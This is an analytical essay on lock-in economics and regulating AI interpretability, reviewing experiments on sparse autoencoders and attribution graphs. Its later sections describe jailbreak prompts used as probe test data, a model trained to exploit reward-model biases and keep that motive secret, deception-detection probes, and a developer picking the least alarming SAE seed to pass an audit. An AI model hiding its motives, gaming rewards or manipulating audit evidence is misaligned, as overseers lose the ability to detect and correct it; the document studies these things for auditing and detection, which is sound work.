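A small example shows how these reasons combine. An old method is worth 2 to a laboratory and a new one is worth 4. Each method also brings a network benefit of 3 times the share of other laboratories that use it. If s is the share of others that have switched, the payoffs are:

Old method: 2 + 3(1 − s)

New method: 4 + 3s

When every laboratory uses the old method, each gets a benefit of 5. A laboratory that switches alone gets only 4, so none switches alone, although each would get 7 if they all switched. If a share s of laboratories has switched, the new method gives each of its users 4 + 3s, and the old method gives each of its users 5 − 3s. The new method is therefore better once more than one sixth of laboratories have switched.

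Now suppose a rule requires evidence from the old method, and a laboratory without it loses 2. This penalty could represent a 10% chance of failing an audit, if failure means a loss of 20. The payoff from the new method falls to 2 + 3s, and a laboratory gains by switching only when more than half of the others have switched.

| Share of others that have switched | Old method | New method | New method with the penalty |
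|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| One sixth | 4.5 | 4.5 | 2.5 |
| One half | 3.5 | 5.5 | 3.5 |
| All | 2 | 7 | 5 |

If there are twenty laboratories and no rule, four must switch before a fifth gains by following. The rule raises the number that must switch first to ten.

The last row also shows that, with the penalty, a laboratory gets 5 if everyone switches, the same as when everyone uses the old method. The penalty cancels the gain from switching, so the laboratories no longer have a reason to organise a joint move, even if the public would be safer with the better method.

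The result depends on how much better the new method is. If it were worth 6 instead of 4 and there were no penalty, someone switching alone would get 6, so they would switch at once. Network benefits can hold back a modest improvement, but a large one can overcome them without coordination. A heavy enough penalty can still hold back a large improvement.

### Excess inertia and what laboratories know about each other

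Economists call it "excess inertia" when users stay with an old standard even though they would be better off if they all switched. In *Standardization, Compatibility, and Innovation* (1985), Joseph Farrell and Garth Saloner found that firms with identical preferences and complete information do not get stuck with the old standard. If the firms decide one after another, the first can switch because it knows the others will follow. Excess inertia becomes possible when firms are unsure what the others want.

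In the example, a laboratory that moves first gets 7 if everyone follows and 4 if nobody does, compared with 5 for staying put. It should move if it thinks the chance that everyone follows is above one third. The penalty lowers the payoffs for moving first to 5 and 2, so the laboratory has no reason to move first even if it is certain that everyone will follow.

Talking helps with the first problem, uncertainty about what other laboratories think of a method. That uncertainty should be smaller among a few frontier laboratories whose researchers read each other's papers than it was among, say, thousands of firms buying typewriters. However, only the regulator can remove the penalty.

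Farrell and Saloner (1986), in *Installed Base and Compatibility*, studied gradual transitions away from a standard that already has committed users. Early switchers bear a disproportionate share of the temporary incompatibility, which can produce excess inertia. But each user who leaves also makes the old standard less useful to those who remain. Because the people leaving don't bear that loss, a market can also move too readily to something new, which Farrell and Saloner call excess momentum. In interpretability, this would mean laboratories abandoning a sound method because it was out of fashion, leaving auditors with years of results that nobody could compare with new ones.

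A laboratory can sometimes avoid choosing between the old method and the new one. *Four Paths to Compatibility* (Farrell and Simcoe, 2011) lists converters and multi-homing (using two systems at once) among the ways to achieve compatibility. Here, multi-homing would mean running the old method for the auditor and the new one for research. The penalty in the example would then become the cost of the extra run.

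### How an early lead becomes permanent

The worked example starts with everyone using the old method and doesn't explain how that came about. *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989) offers an explanation. In its models, technologies improve as more people adopt them, and new users arrive one at a time and choose whichever technology is better for them at that moment.

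One of his illustrations has two technologies, A and B. The first user gets 10 from A or 4 from B. Every ten adoptions of a technology raise its payoff, by 1 for A and by 3 for B. The first user chooses A, which makes A slightly better for the second, and every later user chooses A too. If users had chosen B from the start, its payoff after thirty adoptions would have equaled A's after thirty, and it would have been higher from then on. No user makes a mistake, since each takes the better option available, but B never gets the adoptions it needs to improve.

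A new interpretability method often has poor software, few trained users and no collection of known failures, while the older method has had years of repairs. A fair test on the day of publication could favour the old method even if the new one would be better after the same amount of work. This is a reason to be cautious about the rule of thumb that a laboratory should switch when the new method wins on a benchmark.

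Arthur also showed how chance can decide the outcome. Suppose half of all laboratories prefer method A, half prefer method B, and they arrive in random order. Each laboratory gains 6 from using the method it prefers, plus 1 for each earlier user of the method it chooses. At first, every laboratory follows its own preference. But if A gets seven users ahead, even laboratories that prefer B will choose A, and from then on A's lead only grows. Sooner or later a random run of arrivals will give one method such a lead, but even an observer who knew every laboratory's preferences couldn't predict which one.

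In this model, if a standard makes the first seven laboratories choose A, every later laboratory also chooses A, even if the standard is then repealed. Arthur found that lock-in is hard to reverse with the usual taxes and subsidies, and that rational expectations about what others will choose can make lock-in worse. For example, laboratories that expect auditors to ask for SAE features may start training SAEs before any rule requires it.

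The model's conclusion depends most on the assumption that extra users never stop adding benefits. But the tenth laboratory to use a method probably finds more bugs in its software than the hundredth does. If the benefits level off early, two methods can both stay in use, even after one gains a lead of seven users.

### The dispute over QWERTY

The standard example of lock-in is the keyboard. Langlois and Savage, who have written about standards in medical practice, call its history the keystone of the economic literature on standards. That history comes from *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985). The QWERTY layout appeared on typewriters in the 1870s, and David argued that it then became fixed for three reasons: typists' training and the machines had to match, the layout became cheaper to use as more people learned it, and retraining typists was expensive.

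In the 1930s August Dvorak and a colleague patented a keyboard layout they said was faster. David reported that, according to US Navy experiments, faster typing would repay the cost of retraining typists within ten days of full-time work. Yet hardly anyone switched. David concluded that competition had driven the industry into standardising too early and on the wrong system.

Liebowitz and Margolis (1990), in *The Fable of the Keys*, reviewed the typing experiments and ergonomists' studies and found virtually no evidence that QWERTY was inferior to Dvorak. The Navy study had poor controls, and Dvorak himself had connections to it. A better-controlled study for the US government in the 1950s retrained ten typists on his layout. They needed more than 25 days, at four hours a day, to regain their old speed. After that, they improved more slowly than a matched group practising on QWERTY.

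It is also hard to explain, on David's account, why so few employers paid for retraining if it really paid for itself in ten days. A firm with a large typing pool would have kept most of the gain even if no other firm joined in.

*Typing Errors* (1996), the sceptics' version of their case for Reason magazine, accepts that the past influences the future because some things are durable, but rejects the stronger claim that markets get locked in to choices that are no longer appropriate. Later experiments also favoured the sceptics. In 2009 the economists Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan set up laboratory markets to see how often participants would stay with an inferior product, and found no cases, according to Jane Takes On History's *Battle of the Keys* (2021). However, a laboratory market can hardly include ten years of training or a career built on one product.

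Others still defend parts of the original account. In *Separating Myth from Probability*, Kay (2011) used probability theory and electronic searches to test stories about where the layout came from and how it developed, and found strong support for David and Arthur. But a layout with an accidental origin can still be about as good as its rivals, so this doesn't show that Dvorak was faster.

The sceptics have the stronger argument about keyboards. QWERTY is poor evidence that users often stay with a clearly worse standard, and anyone who says that sparse autoencoders will be "the next QWERTY" has yet to show that another method does the same job better. However, a typist who bought a Dvorak keyboard broke no rule and lost no legal protection, so the evidence that inferior products lose out in free markets has little bearing on a method that a regulator requires.

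### How long should a rule last?

A rule's lifetime matters as well as its content. Suppose that a common method brings a benefit of 1 a year through comparability, for as long as the method is current. Once a better method has superseded it, the rule costs 2 a year. Let q be the chance, each year, that a method still current is superseded before the year's benefit arrives. The chance that it is still current in year t is then (1 − q)ᵗ, and the expected net value of the rule in that year is:

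1 × (1 − q)ᵗ − 2 × [1 − (1 − q)ᵗ] = 3(1 − q)ᵗ − 2

For a rule that lasts T years, one adds up the years:

Expected net value = 3[(1 − q) + (1 − q)² + … + (1 − q)ᵀ] − 2T

If q is 30%, a one-year rule is worth 3 × 0.7 − 2 = 0.10. A five-year rule is worth 3 × 1.94 − 10 = −4.18, where 1.94 is the sum of the terms in the bracket.

| Length of the rule | 10% yearly chance | 30% yearly chance |
|---|---|---|
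| 1 year | +0.70 | +0.10 |
| 3 years | +1.32 | −1.40 |
| 5 years | +1.06 | −4.18 |

These numbers are illustrative, not estimates. Nobody has measured how much the field gains from comparability or loses from an outdated rule, and how quickly new interpretability methods replace old ones is an empirical question.

Still, the formula shows what the answer depends on. At a yearly chance of 10%, the best length for a rule is three years, since the fourth and fifth years each have a slightly negative expected value. Above a yearly chance of one third, even a one-year rule does more harm than good.

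Frequent renewal takes work, which can outweigh its benefits. Five consecutive one-year rules, each naming the current method, would be worth a total of 0.50 at 30%. If each renewal cost the committee and the laboratories more than 0.10, having no rule would be better. At 10%, the five rules would be worth 3.50, so each renewal could cost up to 0.70 before having no rule became better. Annual revision therefore works best in a field that changes slowly, even though revision is less urgent there.

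Another option is to make a stale rule less harmful by letting laboratories easily substitute an equivalent method. The harm might then fall from 2 to 0.5 a year. A five-year rule would then be worth +0.41 even at 30%, almost as much as five one-year rules before renewal costs.

### The case for standardising early

The adoption example can also support a standard, because when network benefits are large, a long period of disagreement can be worse than agreeing on a mediocre method. If the field splits evenly between the two methods, users of the old one get 3.5 and users of the new one get 5.5. The average is 4.5, less than the 5 that everyone would get if they all used the old method, even though it is inferior.

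Agreement also saves laboratories from duplicating much of the work of writing software, building test sets and training dictionaries. *Impact of Industry Conditions on Innovation* cites research in which standards helped technologies reach a critical mass of users and economies of scale.

Competition between standards can delay adoption. Marc Rysman modelled a market with two standards in which firms want to differ from their rivals. The firms may then split between the standards, and consumers put off adopting either. A planner can end this delay by eliminating one standard, after which consumers immediately adopt the other. A laboratory manager who builds nothing while waiting to see whether SAEs or transcoders win is in a similar position to these consumers.

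The literature that warns about lock-in also provides the strongest reason to act early, which is that lock-in can happen without a regulator. No regulator chose QWERTY, and lock-in arises without one in Arthur's models. If officials wait, the field may still settle on one method because a company released a convenient library at the right moment, or because one university taught most of the people whom auditors later hired. An early public standard at least gives outsiders a chance to object.

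A committee that sets an early standard has to choose when it knows least. People learn which method is best by trying several, and an early standard reduces the number they try. Waiting means putting up with a few years of results that don't fit together.

In *Evolving Technologies and Standards Regulation*, Cabral and Salant (2009) studied mobile telephony, where the EU had required a single standard for second-generation networks. Once every firm uses the same technology, a firm that pays to improve it also helps its competitors, so each has less reason to invest. They argue that two separate standards may be a "necessary evil" to keep research spending high.

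This argument is probably weaker for interpretability than for telephones. The leading laboratories already publish many of their methods, so competitors can use them with or without a standard. The argument would apply better to companies that sell interpretability tools. If the law required SAEs, such a company could sell slightly better SAEs but would find few customers for anything else.

### The gap between research and investment

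If early and late standards both have drawbacks, the best time to set them may be somewhere in between. Andrew Tanenbaum's textbook *Computer Networks* attributes a theory about this timing to David Clark, the Internet's chief protocol architect from 1981 to 1989. In this theory, a new subject first attracts a burst of research. After that activity subsides, companies discover the subject and a burst of investment follows. On a graph, the two bursts look like two elephants, and standards should be set in the trough between them.

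If a committee writes a standard while research is under way, people may still understand the subject poorly, and the standard will be bad. If it waits until companies have invested heavily in different approaches, the companies will ignore the standard. If the time between the research and the investment is very short, the committee won't have enough time to write the standard. Tanenbaum's example is OSI, an official set of network protocols that arrived after universities had adopted the Internet's TCP/IP. Manufacturers didn't want to support both, and each waited for another to adopt OSI first.

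Clark denies proposing the theory. His MIT web page lists "The Apocalypse of Two Elephants" among its oddities, with the comment "I never said that". His slides for a 1992 talk to Internet engineers, *A Cloudy Crystal Ball*, do call OSI the standards elephant of yesterday. They describe a choice between a quick process that keeps up with reality and a slow one that leaves time to think, but they contain no argument about a trough.

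The argument is sensible but hard to apply to interpretability. The research hasn't subsided, and heavy investment in compliance could begin as soon as Illinois requires audits in 2028, so the two may overlap with no gap between them. A lull in research is also much easier to identify afterwards than while it is happening, when it may just look like a bad year.

Clark's recent remarks on AI do not support waiting. *What the Internet Can Teach Us About AI* (Woods, 2026) quotes him as saying that regulators came "too late to the party with the Internet" and knew too little. He also thinks that AI is not a "tippy" market, one where a single winner takes everything, because one person can use Claude while another uses Gemini. That holds for chatbots, but an auditor who has to compare five developers has a stronger reason to want the same kind of evidence from all of them. Audits could therefore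 tip towards one method even if the market for AI models does not.

### When theory predicts ossification

In the adoption example, a laboratory will not switch alone if the new method's advantage is smaller than the network benefit plus the penalty. The advantage is 2 and the network benefit is 3, so laboratories could get stuck with the old method even without a rule, but they could escape by agreeing to switch together. If the penalty is at least as large as the advantage, switching together brings no gain either, and the old method can stay in use until someone changes the rule.

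The penalty is large when a laboratory must supply the old evidence regardless of what else it can show, when regulators or courts treat a departure from the standard as suspicious, and when running both methods is expensive. Running both would be expensive with a full suite of SAEs, but not with a linear probe.

A rule does the most harm when methods change quickly and rule-makers review it slowly, particularly if laboratories have meanwhile hired and trained people for the required method. Repealing the rule may then not be enough, because the network benefits, software and staff remain after the penalty has gone.

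Theory gives much less reason to worry about a voluntary list of examples if the field has a few well-informed laboratories and auditors accept other methods on equal terms. These laboratories might still keep using an old technique, but the list would contribute little to that choice.

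## Experiments on sparse autoencoders and attribution graphs

The worked example of adoption used made-up numbers, with the old method worth 2 to a laboratory and the new one worth 4. Finding real values requires comparing methods on actual tasks. Several groups have made such comparisons for sparse autoencoders since early 2025.

Confidence in SAEs was highest around mid-2024. That May, Anthropic researchers described features they had extracted from Claude 3 Sonnet, including one for the Golden Gate Bridge that could steer the model's answers towards the bridge. In an online exchange with the interpretability researcher Sam Marks, a member of Google DeepMind's team later recalled the early hope that SAEs would find properties nobody had thought to look for, represent each one crisply, and ideally break down a model's activations completely. Marks added that many people saw SAEs as a step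 towards "enumerative safety", which depends on an exhaustive and highly accurate account of what a model computes.

A regulator writing a rule at that point would probably have relied on the measures researchers were then reporting: how closely an SAE reconstructs activations, how few features are active at once, and how well a short written description predicts when a feature is active. A developer with good scores on all three would have passed, even though none of them measures whether an SAE helps anyone find dangerous behaviour.

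### Detecting harmful requests

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a test on a downstream task, meaning a practical task that can be described without mentioning interpretability. The task was to detect prompts in which a user asks for something harmful, including those that contain a jailbreak, which is text designed to make a model comply with requests it would normally refuse.

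The researchers compared ordinary linear probes with probes built from SAE features, using Google's Gemma 2 9B model. They expected the SAE probes to do better on unfamiliar prompts. If SAE features match the concepts a model uses, a probe that relies on only a few of them should be less likely to pick up accidental patterns in its training data.

The 4,046 training examples combined harmful requests from one public dataset with harmless ones from another. The researchers added four jailbreaks to some of the harmful prompts, including a role-play script and a string of adversarial characters. They also made some harmful-looking prompts harmless, for example by asking the model only to count the words in an alarming text. The 3,850 unfamiliar test prompts came from other datasets and included two jailbreaks absent from the training data. They also included new harmless requests about alarming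 text, such as repeating it in capitals.

The score was the AUROC, the chance that a detector ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one. A perfect detector scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5. The linear probe scored 1.0 on the training data and 0.999 on the unfamiliar prompts.

The SAE probes did worse. A single feature was not enough to fit even the training data. With about 20 features, the SAE probe was nearly perfect on familiar kinds of prompt but distinctly worse on unfamiliar ones. The researchers had predicted the opposite. They thought the SAEs might have been trained on too little chat data, so they trained them further on chats, but this closed only about half the gap.

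Smith and colleagues also trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction of each activation instead of the activation itself. This lowered the score by only 0.002 on familiar prompts, but by 0.048 on unfamiliar ones, or 0.039 with the SAE that had extra chat training. The largest drop left a score of about 0.95, which means that the detector misranks roughly one pair in twenty, compared with one in a thousand for the ordinary probe. The researchers took the drop as a sign that the SAE discards information about harmful intent.

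SAEs did help with one task, checking the data. One of the features that best separated harmful from harmless examples seemed to respond to question marks. Only the harmless dataset contained questions, so a detector could have scored well just by detecting question marks. The researchers removed this and similar clues before the main comparison. They point out that this made the comparison somewhat unfair to SAEs, because the linear probe might otherwise have learned the same false clues and done worse on new prompts.

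The test does not show why the SAE probes failed. The model may not represent "harmful intent" as a single concept, or the SAE may have missed that concept. Smith and colleagues became unsure whether even a perfect SAE should beat a linear probe here. Still, this and other negative results led the team to make fundamental SAE research a lower priority. One of those other results, from the evaluation organisation Apollo Research, is directly relevant to the invented clause about deception. Apollo found that linear probes also outperformed SAE probes at detecting deceptive behaviour.

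### Over a hundred other datasets

A single task might have suited SAEs badly. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, used 113 datasets, each of which poses a yes-or-no question about a text, such as whether a headline appeared on the front page or whether a sentence is grammatical. They chose difficult conditions because they expected SAEs to help there. Some probes were trained on as few as two examples, and others on data with very unequal numbers of yes and no answers. In further tests, they flipped up to half of the training labels at random or tested the probes on a different kind of text from the training data.

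Their main comparison imitates a practitioner choosing a method. The practitioner trains five ordinary kinds of classifier on a model's activations, picks the one that does best on validation examples, and measures its performance on fresh test examples. The researchers then repeat the process with SAE probes added to the options. If SAEs are useful, adding them should improve the results on average. The design also prevents the common mistake of trying many SAEs on the test examples and reporting the one that happened to do best.

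With plenty of balanced data, the practitioner chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and average performance fell slightly. When data were scarce or unbalanced, the practitioner chose SAE probes more often, for up to 40 datasets, but average performance still did not improve meaningfully. Validation examples are a poor guide when labels are wrong or the test data differ in kind from the training data, so for those conditions Kantamneni and colleagues compared an SAE probe directly with logistic regression, a standard linear classifier. Logistic regression did better on average under both conditions.

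In one experiment, researchers tested whether an SAE feature could detect the phrase "living room". An automated description of the feature read "mentions of living rooms", and it scored 0.99 on English text. When the researchers translated the prompts into French, the score fell to 0.64 because the feature was not active on the French phrase. An auditor who relied on a feature labelled "deception" could likewise miss deception in any language or style of writing that nobody had checked.

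The study also shows that a weak baseline can easily make a new method look better than it is. Anthropic researchers had reported a slight advantage for SAE probes that use the whole prompt rather than only its last token. In Kantamneni and colleagues' tests, SAE probes that used only the last token beat the baselines on 2.2% of datasets. That figure rose to 19.6% when the SAE probes could use the whole prompt and the baseline could not, but was only 8.7% when both could. A standards committee that had seen only the 19.6% figure might have thought the method was improving quickly.

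The researchers compared eight SAE designs published between October 2023 and December 2024. Newer designs tended to do slightly better, but the trend was not statistically significant. For this purpose, a clause requiring the latest design would have done little better than one naming the original.

### Whether probing is a fair test

Marks objected to the conclusions that the DeepMind team drew from its test. He argued that even if an SAE broke activations down perfectly into concepts that people understand, a probe restricted to a few of those concepts might still generalise no better than an ordinary one. In his view, the experiment tested whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on a small number of sensible concepts. If they do not, the result counts against a hope about interpretability in general but is little evidence about how well SAEs decompose activations.

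He suggested a fairer test, in which a person reads the feature descriptions and decides which features the classifier may use. Marks and others had done this with a classifier that guessed people's occupations from short biographies and relied partly on gender. They reduced the bias by removing the features related to gender, without any labelled data that separated gender from occupation. However, he acknowledged that deleting gendered words from the biographies later turned out to work well too, so the task was easier than it had seemed.

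A member of the DeepMind team replied that the probing test was only one of several reasons for the change of view. Other practical tests had also failed, SAEs had many known defects, and the few successes seemed rather contrived. The team member added that if the case for SAEs is that they are useful, they should work on tasks people care about, such as detecting harmful intent. A result slightly below the linear probe would have been acceptable, but a large gap suggested that the SAE had failed to find the right concepts.

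Marks is right that the probing tests cannot settle how well SAEs decompose activations. Kantamneni and colleagues similarly concede about their own study that even access to the model's true concepts might give a probe only a mild advantage. But for a regulator who wants to detect deceptive answers, the direct comparison matters more, whatever the reason for the gap. Marks also agreed that people who had hoped SAEs would give an exhaustive account of the model should now expect considerably less of them.

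### Steering and the problem of labels

Steering means changing a model's activations to push its answers towards a concept. Auditors can use it to check a feature's label. If strengthening a feature called "deception" doesn't change how deceptive the answers are, the label may be wrong.

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared steering methods on two Gemma 2 models, using 500 concepts for each of two layers in each model. The concepts came from the published labels of SAE features. A language model scored the steered answers from 0 to 2 on each of three criteria: whether they included the concept, followed the user's instruction and read fluently. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so a weak result on one lowers it more than it would lower a simple average. Scores of 2, 2 and 1 give 3 ÷ (½ + ½ + 1) = 1.5, and a zero on any criterion makes the overall score zero.

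They also tested how well each method detects a concept in a text, again using AUROC. The table gives averages for some of the methods.

| Method | Detection (at most 1) | Steering (at most 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning | Not tested | 0.615 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| SAE feature chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
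| SAE feature chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |

Difference in means is a very simple method that takes the difference between the average activations on texts that contain the concept and on texts that don't. It beat SAEs at both detection and steering. Linear probes did much better than SAEs at detection but worse at steering, so the best choice depends on the task. For steering, asking the model to include the concept worked best.

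The two SAE rows differ only in how the researchers chose the feature. Detection was poor when they relied on the published label, with a score of 0.695, but rose to 0.917 when they used labelled examples to find the feature that best matched the concept. The dictionaries often contained a useful feature, but the label identified the wrong one. Wu and colleagues accept that the poor result is partly due to the automatic labelling. They also report that a classifier that only counts words scored 0.914, which suggests that many of the texts contained fairly obvious clues.

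Two later papers defend SAEs on this benchmark. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) reports that choosing features more carefully closes most of the gap. Researchers usually choose a feature by looking at the texts on which it is active, but according to the paper, those texts are a poor guide to whether the feature is good for steering, and the feature's effect on the model's output is a better one.

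Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, labelled SAE features differently, using posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites where users tag their posts with topics such as "baseball". For each tag, they looked for features that were active mainly on posts with that tag, and kept the 50 best matches. With these labels, steering came close to the LoRA score in *AxBench* and far exceeded the earlier SAE results. Unlike the 2025 paper, they found that choosing features by their effect on the output helped only modestly.

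The full title of Jørgensen and Hansen's paper says that SAEs can outperform simple baselines. In their tests, SAEs outperformed difference in means but not prompting. The comparison also somewhat favours SAEs, because Jørgensen and Hansen kept the concepts that their dictionaries represented well, while Wu and colleagues sampled from a general list. Prompting scores rose too, possibly because the new labels were simpler. Jørgensen and Hansen describe steering with SAE features as controlled damage to the model. They think it has little use in products but could help researchers confirm what a feature represents.

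The replies show that the first *AxBench* figures understated what SAEs can do. A rule banning SAEs in early 2025 because of those figures would have been as premature as one requiring them in 2024. However, the improvement relies on a new labelling method that needs labelled data, and one of the main attractions of SAEs was that they could find concepts without any.

### A model that has learned nothing

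The hypothetical rule from mid-2024 might have required a minimum score for the descriptions of SAE features. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested whether such scores depend on what a model has learned. They trained SAEs on the Pythia language models (70 million to 6.9 billion parameters) and on copies with random numbers in place of the learned parameters.

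To score a feature, a language model first describes the texts on which the feature is active. The same model then gets this description and texts with some words marked, and judges whether the marked words are the ones that activate the feature. The more often it is right, the higher the score.

In many settings the features from the random models scored about as well as those from the trained models, and the two had similar reconstruction scores. The difference in description scores narrowed as the models grew. As a control, Heap and colleagues fed a trained model fresh random noise in place of each word, and the descriptions were then almost useless, as expected. The scoring method can therefore detect a complete absence of structure, but it often cannot distinguish a model that has learned language from one that has learned nothing.

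This is probably because text itself has structure, some of which a random network can pass on. An SAE may therefore find a feature that is active on a particular word even though the network has computed nothing of interest. Heap and colleagues found that features from random models were mostly active on one or a few tokens, while those in the later layers of trained models were active on a wider range. The trained models contained more abstract features, but the average score did not reflect this difference.

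For a regulator, this may be the most worrying of these findings. A developer could have met a minimum description score with an SAE trained on a model with random parameters, so the score provides little evidence that anybody has understood the model. The result is about the score, and the paper doesn't claim that SAEs learn nothing from trained models.

Average scores can also mislead. Smith and colleagues describe an artificial SAE in which nearly all features respond to particular pairs of words, while a few uninterpretable features are responsible for the reconstruction. If 99,000 of 100,000 features respond to word pairs, the average description score will be excellent, even though the descriptions explain almost nothing about how the SAE reproduces the model's activations. Smith and colleagues recommend giving more weight to features that are active more often.

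The same kind of control had earlier exposed a problem with saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly influenced a classifier's decision. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Julius Adebayo and colleagues replaced a classifier's learned parameters with random ones and computed the maps again. Some popular methods produced almost the same maps, so those maps could hardly be explaining what the classifier had learned. Other methods passed. A rule that required only "a saliency map" would have accepted both kinds, and people could not easily have told them apart by looking at the maps.

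### Different features from the same model

An audit requirement also assumes that two competent teams would find roughly the same thing. Training an SAE starts from random numbers set by a seed. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs on the same model and data and changed only the seed. For an SAE with 131,000 features on one part of Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features were shared across seeds. The pattern held for three language models and several SAE designs. Older ReLU SAEs with a sparsity penalty were more stable than newer TopK SAEs.

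Two developers with identical models might therefore report different lists of "features related to deception" because they used different random seeds to train their SAEs. A developer could also train several SAEs and submit the one with the least alarming list.

The 30% figure may overstate the problem. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) estimated how likely each feature is to reappear in another training run. The stable features carried most of the information needed to reconstruct activations and preserve the model's predictions. The unstable ones each had little effect and mostly responded to rare details of wording.

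Even the unstable features are not pure noise, because two SAEs can find the same small region of the activation space but represent it with different arrows. On a flat sheet of paper, for instance, combinations of the arrows (1, 0) and (0, 1) can reach any point, and so can combinations of (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71). Gerasimov and colleagues found such shared regions in a synthetic model whose true features they knew. A rule could perhaps require developers to report these regions, or only features that reappear across several seeds, but the clause about SAE features requires neither.

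Better general scores alone would not solve the problem. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) concludes that an SAE's functional behaviour does not guarantee reproducible features.

### The case for SAEs as a source of hypotheses

Most of these tests give SAEs a task where somebody already knows what to look for. This gives linear probes an advantage, because they learn from labelled examples of exactly that property. Supporters of SAEs now tend to stress their use in suggesting explanations that nobody had thought of. In the exchange with Marks, one DeepMind researcher compared SAEs with clustering, which groups data without labels. A grouping can be useful without being the only correct one, so disagreement between seeds matters less when researchers check each suggestion by other means.

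Kantamneni and colleagues found other examples like the question marks in the DeepMind data. In a dataset of texts by people and by ChatGPT, an SAE feature that responded mostly to full stops distinguished the two fairly well, with a score of 0.82. The researchers checked and found that the AI texts were more likely to end in a full stop and the human texts in a space. In a well-known dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, another feature led them to suspect that many of the labels were wrong. In a sample of 1,000 sentences, 25% of the labels differed from the vote of three language models.

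Simpler methods could find these problems too. Kantamneni and colleagues ran an ordinary linear classifier over a large collection of text, and its strongest responses also pointed to punctuation. The classifier also identified mislabelled sentences in the grammar dataset. SAEs still have some practical advantages. They separate several clues at once, whereas a single classifier mixes them together, and public websites already describe many SAE features.

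This is a reasonable case for keeping SAEs available, but a weak one for requiring them. Nobody has established that they generate better hypotheses than techniques that use fewer resources, including some that don't need access to a model's internals. Marks describes an exercise in which teams tried to discover a model's hidden objective. SAEs had seemed useful, but a semantic search of the training data, which looks for passages with a similar meaning, also worked well. Setting a pass mark for hypothesis generation is also difficult. An auditor can count the hypotheses in a report, but a large number may only reflect how much time the developer had.

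### How often attribution graphs help

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even in those cases, the graphs captured only a small part of what the model was doing. The researchers published successful cases, which they call a biased sample.

If the same rate held in an audit of 40 suspicious answers, the graphs would help with about ten. The other 30 answers might be harmless, or they might involve something the method cannot show. A rule requiring a graph for every suspicious answer would still produce 40 graphs, and an inexperienced auditor might not know which ones to trust.

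The poetry experiments illustrate why the absence of a feature is poor evidence that the model isn't doing something. Before Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote the second line of a rhyming couplet, features for possible rhymes such as "rabbit" were already active, and suppressing them changed the line. Lindsey and colleagues found such features in about half of the poems they examined. In the rest, the model may not have planned ahead, or the transcoder may have failed to capture the planned word.

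One experiment comes closer to a safety audit. The researchers studied a model that Anthropic had trained to exploit known biases in reward models, which score a model's answers during training, and to keep this motive secret. A feature representing these biases was active in all 100 test dialogues, but in only one of the same short texts without the dialogue format. The model also tended to add an unrequested rhyme after writing a poem. Suppressing features related to the biases cut the probability of the extra rhyme from about 48% to about 12%. For a different habit, recommending chocolate in recipes, most of the influence in the graph ran through features unrelated to the biases.

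This is good evidence that the method can reveal a motive the model does not mention. But the researchers already knew the motive, which a real auditor would not. Lindsey and colleagues warn against exaggerating how ready the method is for safety audits. They see a "very significant likelihood" that it would miss important computation, and consider its gaps too large for it to guarantee that powerful models are safe.

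Some checks on the graphs are also weaker than they may appear. When the researchers suppress features to test a graph, their technique fixes the activations before a chosen layer, so certain direct effects on other features match the graph automatically. They therefore give most weight to changes in the model's answers, such as "Sacramento" instead of "Austin".

### Tests by other researchers

Groups outside Anthropic have begun to use and test the method. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring model internals, hosts replications and extensions by researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Decode. The replications are not fully independent, because the method's inventors at Anthropic took part.

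*DifFRACT* (2026) reports a test on FLUX.1 [schnell], a model that generates images. The paper's graphs predict how strongly one feature influences another. The researchers checked these predictions by switching off the first feature in the original model and measuring the change in the second. The predictions were about as accurate as those Anthropic had reported for a language model, though the two tests differed. All 86 target features came from the paper's own case studies, so accuracy might be lower for features chosen at random. The results support the claim that the graphs describe real influences, at least in those cases, but don't show whether the graphs help an auditor find a problem.

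Another difficulty is that a person has to group and name the features in each graph. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) describes a way to group them automatically, which would save labour and could make graphs from different teams easier to compare. It also describes a study in which Hanna and Ameisen count a model as planning a rhyme only if it represents the word before writing it and that representation affects the word it writes. With conditions like these, a hypothesis can fail, which is harder when researchers pick out an interesting path after drawing the graph. However, Ameisen helped to develop attribution graphs, so this study too is partly the inventors' own work.

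*Understanding AI from the Inside*, a review from November 2026, reports that the imitation model underlying attribution graphs still agrees with the original model on only about half of prompts. A more useful test for regulators would resemble the one that Kantamneni and colleagues ran for SAEs. Some auditors would use attribution graphs and others only simpler tools to look for hidden problems in many models, and researchers would count the problems each group found.

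### Failing a task and being superseded

A regulator might drop SAEs from a rule because they fail at the task or because a newer method does it better, and these two reasons call for different precautions.

SAEs were worse at detecting harmful requests than linear probes, which date from 2016. A rule requiring SAEs in mid-2024 would have imposed a method already worse for this purpose than an older, simpler one. An annual search for newer techniques could easily have missed the mistake, but comparing SAEs with a simple baseline before publication would probably have caught it. The probing and steering tests used models from 2024, so anyone relying on the exact gaps would first need to repeat the comparison on current models.

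The evidence that newer methods have superseded SAEs is less clear. *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (2025) argues that transcoders are more interpretable than SAEs. If that advantage rests on automatic description scores, it needs the same check against random models that Heap and colleagues applied to SAEs. Attribution graphs can trace how features lead to an answer, which SAEs alone cannot do. That makes them better for studying mechanisms, but researchers can still use SAEs to check datasets.

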